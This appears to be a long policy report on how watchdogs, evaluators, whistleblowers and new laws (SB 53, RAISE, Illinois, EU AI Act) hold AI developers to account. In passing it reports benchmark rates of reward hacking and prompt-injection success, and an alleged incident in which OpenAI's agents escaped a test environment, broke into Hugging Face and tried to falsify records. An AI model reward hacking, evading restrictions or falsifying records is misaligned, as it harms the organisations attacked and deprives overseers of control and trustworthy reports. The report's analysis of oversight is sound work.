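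Evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers for tests. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Charging them might make it dependent on their approval. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, does charge developers, and *We are committed to transparency* explains that it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. If it worked for free, its donors would in effect be paying for tests that rich companies could easily afford.

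Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs access to unreleased models and private documents. Barnes admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free access as one example. A company could hurt METR more by ending its access to unreleased models than by cancelling a contract, because donors can replace only the money.

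Access also limits what evaluators can tell the public. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects legitimate secrets, but it means few colleagues could notice if a researcher had been too lenient.

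The right to publish its findings matters at least as much to METR's independence as who pays. METR has this right in its current work at Anthropic, but did not have it when it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to call that earlier work an audit, because it had not provided meaningful oversight.

Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, and it discloses sponsorship and data agreements. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses these investments, but still gains financially when the industry does well.

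### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan sells services to companies whose models it also ranks in public. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes BiH. It has raised $40 million from investors, and developers have cited it in 11 recent system cards. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

In late 2026, Gray Swan launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. This presumably means that no developer pays for its own rating, but Gray Swan earns revenue from developers and could use it to fund the evaluations.

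The results show no obvious favouritism towards customers. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without really doing the task. xAI's Grok 4.7 did this 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Nvidia had worked with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks, but one of Nvidia's open models came last at resisting prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. These attacks succeeded against it 94.3% of the time.

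OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. Because Kolter sits on the foundation's board, readers might reasonably want someone else to repeat that test, although OpenAI's good score isn't evidence of bias.

Gray Swan also has an opposing commercial incentive. It sells Cygnal, a product that monitors AI systems and blocks harmful outputs, so it benefits if potential customers believe models are unsafe without extra protection. Kolter told reporters that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves would want to know whether it behaves well by default, and those companies are potential buyers of Cygnal. Publishing the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them would guard against both incentives better than a statement about funding.

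### Where the staff go

Barnes thought hiring was the main constraint on METR's research. METR needs people who could otherwise work for AI developers to judge those developers' increasingly complex safety arguments. She complained of the "skyrocketing" pay the companies offered. METR's highest-paid technical employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, a high salary for a nonprofit.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on California's frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers, six of whom changed jobs during or after their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, two others to Coefficient Giving, one to the California Office of Emergency Services and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. This is only a small example of how people move between jobs, because the 18 are not a random sample and most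 of them were never watchdogs.

Each of these moves takes someone out of a small field, though not always to join a developer. Stein-Perlman, for example, went from watching companies to advising on donations. The moves can also do some good, since a developer that hires someone who has studied oversight may write better policies, and a grantmaker needs staff who can tell good evaluations from bad ones. People who hope to work for a developer one day may also hesitate to criticise it, which is almost impossible to measure because it would show only in what they don't publish.

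### Can AI tools make monitoring cheaper?

Much of the work is reading and comparing long documents, which AI models do quickly. If AI tools cut the reading in the estimate above from eight hours to two, the comparison from eight to four, the archiving from two hours to half an hour and the testing from 30 hours to 15, the total per release would fall from 64 hours to 37.5. The writing, checking and correspondence would still take 16 of those hours. A small watchdog covering seven releases a month for a year would then need about two people instead of 3.4.

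The available evidence suggests that AI agents moderately reduce the work of outside scrutiny. They helped Wan and colleagues search for company disclosures and helped Wijk and colleagues read the Hugging Face transcripts, but they missed or misjudged some evidence, so people still have to check their work. Wijk's team also couldn't rule out that the OpenAI model had misled them, and any watchdog that uses a developer's model to check that developer would have the same problem.

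Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has summarised an economic argument that supports the same conclusion. It holds that as AI makes tasks cheaper to do, people's capacity to verify the results becomes the scarce resource. The argument is theoretical, but it fits watchdogs well. A false accusation could ruin a small organisation's credibility, so somebody has to confirm each finding before publishing it, however fast a model produced it.

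AI may have made some outside scrutiny more expensive. In December 2025, the AI Incident Database's hosting costs jumped because traffic had outgrown the free capacity of its servers. In November, it had sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database. McGregor wondered whether AI agents accounted for some of the traffic.

### What nobody is watching

With so few people, watchdogs concentrate on the best-known developers. The Future of Life Institute's index covered eight companies in December 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). It had added Mistral by July 2026. The July edition graded seven of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, leaving out Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Other studies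 have scored some of these, but usually only once, and a single score doesn't show whether a company kept its promises the following year.

The index didn't grade Nvidia either, although Gray Swan found one of its models the easiest to hijack. It also didn't grade Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose model was among the worst for reward hacking. The watchdogs that compare documents had given little attention to either company.

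Outside groups probably also miss problems that appear in languages other than English. The Midas Project, Encode, AI Lab Watch and METR are all American and publish in English. To follow a Korean company such as Naver as closely as they follow OpenAI, they would need someone who could read its Korean announcements and test its models in Korean. A safeguard can also work in English but fail in another language, and testers who use only English won't find that failure.

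Each organisation looks for the kind of harm it exists to prevent or record. METR concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI systems. The AI Incident Database can record harms only after they have happened and somebody has reported them. Johnston wrote in 2024 that almost nobody else was running corporate campaigns about catastrophic AI risks, although Accountable Tech, another advocacy group, ran similar campaigns about nearer-term risks. All of these organisations can miss small harms spread over many people. If a little-known company's chatbot gave slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people, few might realise it, and none might think it worth reporting.

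## What legal and professional risks do critics and their sources run?

Small watchdogs can also be drawn into expensive lawsuits. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. It sent them as part of Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was trying to stop the restructuring. The nonprofits weren't parties to the case, but American courts allow each side to seek evidence from outsiders.

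### What OpenAI asked for

On 19 August 2025, a man with legal documents knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, while Johnston was away. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the organisation and one for him. The same month, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Other recipients included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

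OpenAI asked about links to Musk, but it also asked for much more.

| Recipient | Some of what OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
| The Midas Project and Johnston | All funding sources, with dates and amounts; documents on OpenAI's governance and structure |
| Encode and Calvin | Encode's financial backers; communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law |
| San Francisco Foundation | Any relationship with Mark Zuckerberg or Meta; information on OpenAI's structure and governance |
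| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents on an earlier AI safety bill and on a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly explained the subpoenas after Calvin complained about them on X in October. He said that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, and that Musk could in theory be backing them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

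Part of this explanation is reasonable. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had reason to ask whether he was funding the campaign. But it could have asked only about Musk's funding. Johnston said he would happily have answered, and noted that his group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

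Kwon also suggested that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, Futurism reported. That would mean it formed in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI. Johnston's answer therefore doesn't refute Kwon's point about the timing, but the timing isn't evidence that Musk paid for anything.

The request about SB 53 is the hardest to justify. Encode was working to pass the bill while OpenAI was asking California to change it. Goldman reports that OpenAI wanted the state to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented to align it with other standards. Either way, Encode's messages would have shown OpenAI how the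 bill's supporters were negotiating and whom they were talking to.

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm them with paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. The breadth of the requests makes these allegations about OpenAI's motives plausible, but an overly aggressive legal team could also explain it.

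### What the court did

In August 2025, according to Field, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (evidence-gathering) that OpenAI sought. Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI, and on any involvement by Meta, until later in the case.

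Neither step was a finding that OpenAI had tried to intimidate anyone. OpenAI eventually won the lawsuit because the court found that Musk had brought his claims too late (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions*, 2026). That result doesn't settle whether the subpoenas were proper.

Encode told OpenAI that it received no funding from Musk and so would hand over nothing. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied. Johnston's lawyer told him that he didn't have to produce everything, and he too had avoided complying in full.

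### What the subpoenas cost

The recipient of a subpoena needs a lawyer even if they hand over nothing. Encode found one who worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching an organisation's records and contesting a subpoena in court would be expensive. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

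Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs. He says every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. He hasn't named the insurers, and a small group whose work is accusing rich companies might have struggled to get cover anyway. But if his account is right, the subpoenas did damage that a judge could not undo by narrowing them. Without insurance, The Midas Project has to worry more about the cost of defending its next accusation, even if it is true.

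The subpoenas could also have exposed other people. The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and had organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. If the group had complied in full, OpenAI could have learned which former employees had talked. California's shield law usually protects reporters who refuse to name a source, but a watchdog that is not a news organisation may have less protection.

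### Testing a product without permission

People who test AI products face a different legal problem, because the testing itself may break the company's rules. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid users to bypass its safety mitigations, which is what testers do to check whether those mitigations work. The company can suspend a tester's account without going to court.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported his first results showing that the product could reproduce images very close to frames from well-known films. It banned him again after he opened another account and reported more results.

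Testers also face some legal uncertainty under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, so a careful tester is unlikely to go to prison. But companies can still bring civil claims, and it is less clear that "security research" includes testing whether a chatbot is biased or gives dangerous medical advice.

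Copyright law may also pose a risk, because it prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering tests of AI trustworthiness. The office recommended against it in 2024, partly because it thought the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans, not from copyright law.

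### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to remove these risks. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a company's systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects testers from losing their accounts.

The second promise is harder to keep because a company's filters can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal when both ask for bomb-making instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a fair and independent appeal. They argue that companies' existing access programmes for researchers are a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in and may prefer researchers it expects to be friendly.

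*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, proposes making the safe harbour part of a wider system for handling flaws. Testers would follow agreed rules of conduct and report what they found on a standard form. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to sue the people who sent them. A shared service would pass each report to every company affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

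OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already offer researchers some legal protection through their vulnerability reporting policies or bug bounties. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI clarified that its protection covers research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta, however, reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the protection of a researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's judgement of her motives.

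These protections also leave gaps. A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Google prefers users to report through the product. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. It covers more than a promise not to sue because it includes limited exemptions from the customer's terms of service.

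### Monitors of social media who also test chatbots

In 2023 X, the social network Musk owns, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hate speech on the platform. X claimed, among other things, that the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed. An AI developer could try the same argument against someone who collects a chatbot's answers in breach of its terms, although the dismissal makes that less attractive in California.

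In December 2025, the US government announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who lives in the United States as a permanent resident. A judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. The bans concerned social media, but Ahmed's group also tests AI products, including ten chatbots it examined with CNN. Foreign researchers who need a visa to work with American developers or universities may see the bans as a warning.

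### What insiders are allowed to disclose

Outsiders often depend on employees to learn what happens inside a company, and employees have more to lose. They usually sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI also once made departing staff sign lifetime promises not to criticise it, according to a former researcher's court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025).

Even officials with legal powers may need insiders' help. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has tested that claim. The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI.

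Since January 2026, SB 53 has given legal protection to some of these employees, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

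The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover telling a newspaper, a watchdog or a visiting evaluator. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees that a test was skipped may not qualify, though other California laws could still protect her.

One former employee is relying on those other laws. Devin Kim, an engineer, says xAI fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says he was fired shortly before he was due to give a presentation on safety to xAI's leaders. His lawsuit, published in Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), relies on general protections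 in California's Labor Code, among other claims. He lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect. His account is an allegation, and he filed the case only in June 2026, so for nine months the public learned nothing from his dismissal about xAI's safety practices.

### The departures from OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI by choice in the autumn of 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He argued in a resignation essay, quoted by the blogger Zvi, that AI companies need to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

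Robinson's criticism carries weight because he wrote many of the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of it "substantial and correct". But Robinson gave up his access to the next system card when he resigned to speak freely, and OpenAI lost someone who had been arguing for more caution from inside.

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had opened a leak investigation after The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September that the company's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside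 researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It did not say publicly what the further breach was.

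Each researcher gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, without giving details. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid AI designs that hide a model's reasoning, but says he had permission and had removed company secrets. Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the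 problem.

All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. Korbak calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, but they make these denials difficult to check. OpenAI said Signal was not an approved channel, though using it wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. A company that finds unapproved, self-deleting conversations while investigating a leak has fair grounds for concern, but OpenAI hasn't published the evidence needed to judge whether it had grounds to fire anyone.

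The researchers had also disagreed with OpenAI before the investigation. They had pressed the company to make sure outsiders and employees could still monitor models' reasoning, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the letter the researchers published after they were dismissed. Later in October, it announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The pilot is some evidence against the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to abandon outside evaluators.

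But an evaluator inside a company learns much less if staff are afraid to talk. Clear rules would help. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except on certain subjects, such as the design of its models. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

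### Has any of this reduced scrutiny?

The critics who received subpoenas have kept criticising OpenAI. Four months after Calvin's complaint, Nolan reported The Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Calvin publicly sided with the watchdog. The Midas Project and Calvin's group challenged OpenAI again after the attack on Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute has published two more editions of its index, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its chatbot tests after its head received a visa ban. Calvin did wait about two months before speaking publicly about his subpoena, but he says this was because he didn't want to distract from the negotiations over the law.

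Outside testing continues despite these risks. Thousands of people attack models in Gray Swan's competitions with the developers' permission, and others publish jailbreaks without it. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers fear suspension or legal action, but nobody has measured how many tests this fear has prevented. It probably deters testing most at universities and other institutions that have lawyers to consult and depend on keeping their accounts.

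Insiders were also speaking openly shortly before the dismissals. Wang said she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers. When Achiam criticised the 2025 subpoenas, he wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career, but Zvi still listed him as an OpenAI employee a year later.

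The evidence since the dismissals is more worrying but weaker. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and the colleagues are anonymous, though that is to be expected if they are afraid. Zvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, known something that made them side with the company, or followed ordinary advice not to discuss a personnel matter.

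All of this evidence comes from people who spoke, so it would miss a former employee who decided not to call a reporter, or a small nonprofit that dropped a report because it couldn't get insurance. A better test would be to ask reporters and evaluators how many employees contacted them each month before and after October 2026, or to survey staff anonymously at several developers and see whether willingness to talk fell more at OpenAI than elsewhere.

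If employees became much less willing to talk, the chance of exposure would fall much more for some failures than for others. Suppose each employee who knows about a failure independently has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, and fear halves this to 2.5%.

| Employees who know | Chance that someone tells, at 5% each | At 2.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

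With these invented numbers, a failure that 100 people know about would almost certainly come out anyway, while one that ten people know about would be only a little over half as likely to. The public could therefore keep hearing plenty of criticism from OpenAI's staff while losing almost half its chance of learning about a test result that only a few of them had seen.

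## Do new laws and audits move the burden to developers?

If developers had to show that they had kept their promises, less would depend on watchdogs and nervous employees. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union partly require this, mostly by making companies publish more about their own checks. Illinois will also make large developers hire an independent auditor, but not until 2028.

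### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million), and only they face its civil penalties.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company must describe in it its approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, protecting unreleased model weights, using third parties to assess risks and managing the use of models inside the company. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

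When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

These duties make some voluntary promises legally binding, because a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the company still decides what to promise. SB 53 doesn't set a danger threshold or require all developers to run a particular test. A company can comply with the rule on third-party evaluators by truthfully reporting that it used none.

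The law also covers some of what happens inside companies, which outsiders can rarely check. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a watchdog can't compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.

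### Which incidents must companies report?

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law defines that risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

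The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a company whose agents break into several organisations could still reasonably argue that it has nothing to report under these rules. The theft by OpenAI's agents caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The rule on deception might apply, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to falsify records during a test of hacking, not of deception. But OpenAI could argue that escaping a badly secured test environment isn't deception, or that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

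Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address a weakness of reporting deadlines that begin when a company discovers an incident, because a company that isn't looking for incidents may never discover one it has to report. Anthropic took about three months to find the first of its break-ins.

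Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public, so it doesn't have to act on them. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

### How large is a $1 million penalty?

SB 53 sets penalties according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project in early 2026, compared this maximum with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. A single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the annual rate at more than $65 billion by the end of July, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

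The penalty also looks small in the earlier deterrence example, where it would take a penalty above about $42 million to deter a company that could gain $10 million by releasing a model too early. To reach that amount, a California court would need to find at least 42 violations and impose the maximum penalty of $1 million for each. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a single skipped test might count as only one. Even if an auditor were certain to catch the breach, one maximum penalty would be a tenth of the company's gain.

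New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so 15 violations would be enough. New York originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and under those limits three would have been enough.

In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents, and the company may have to explain in public why it broke its own rules. That publicity probably matters more than the statutory fine to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so the law still relies heavily on reputation.

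### What has California's attorney general done?

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that New York's law expressly bars private lawsuits over violations, while California's doesn't expressly bar them and lets employees sue over retaliation. A watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade a state official to take the case.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. The two companies had disclosed the attack four months earlier, so the case shows that the state is willing to pursue a known failure but doesn't show that it can find failures itself.

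The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to track because the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Confidential investigations are normal, but they mean the group can't tell whether the state rejected its reading of the framework, is still considering it or never looked at it.

### Seven schemes compared

The table covers the main American laws, the European rules and the White House accord as they stood in December 2026.

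| Scheme and status | Who must look? | Who sees non-public evidence? | Who pays? | Must the company respond? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | The company | The state sees incident reports and summaries | The company, for its own checks | It must follow its framework, but need not answer outside findings | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | A state office sees incident reports and summaries | Large developers fund the office | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
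| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The company and a yearly auditor | The auditor | The company | It must publish the audit, but need not adopt the recommendations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | A state-approved verifier, if the company hires one | Usually the company | No | None for declining an audit |
| California AB 1405, registry due by 2029 | Nobody, but auditors must register | The auditor, if there is an audit | Usually the company | No | An auditor can lose its registration |
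| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | The company; the European Commission may | The Commission and experts it appoints | The company, for its own checks | Yes, the Commission can demand corrective measures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, voluntary | An evaluator that the company works with | Whoever the company lets in | No binding rule | No legal duty | None |

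None of the American laws requires a company to answer a credible finding from an uninvited outsider, and in the Belfer Center study, only 14% of serious findings led to a specific, documented response. A law could require developers to acknowledge such findings and explain their response, without forcing them to accept every criticism.

New York's law is similar to California's, with some additions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it happened. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the program and charges large developers for its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements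 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. With technical staff, the office could do a lot of checking, but the law leaves the first round to the developers.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power to investigate. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Gallagher compares the code to the American laws because its signatories also write safety frameworks and agree to follow them. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified one and found none.

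The European fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $65 billion for a full year, a 3% fine would be $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But companies will take the fines seriously only if they believe the Commission has the staff to find breaches and the political support to punish them.

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company that broke this pledge or chose a weak auditor or evaluator would face no legal penalty.

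### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must describe whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. An outsider can't answer these questions by reading a system card.

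The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can request access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details. If it could justify the redaction, a company could hide the evidence for an embarrassing finding from the officials who would have to act on it.

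The audit also would not necessarily check whether a company reported every incident to the state on time. The audit provision refers to the requirements of "this Section", which covers frameworks, public reports and truthful statements, while the duty to report incidents to the state is in another section. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations. An auditor would still examine how the company follows its own plan for handling incidents, since the framework must include one.

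### California prepares for audits it doesn't require

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

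The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to hire a verifier. But the law gives companies a modest reason to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or carries out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law must first join a public registry. Registered auditors can't audit their own work or have relationships that would impair their independence. They must list material gaps in the evidence they saw. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules.

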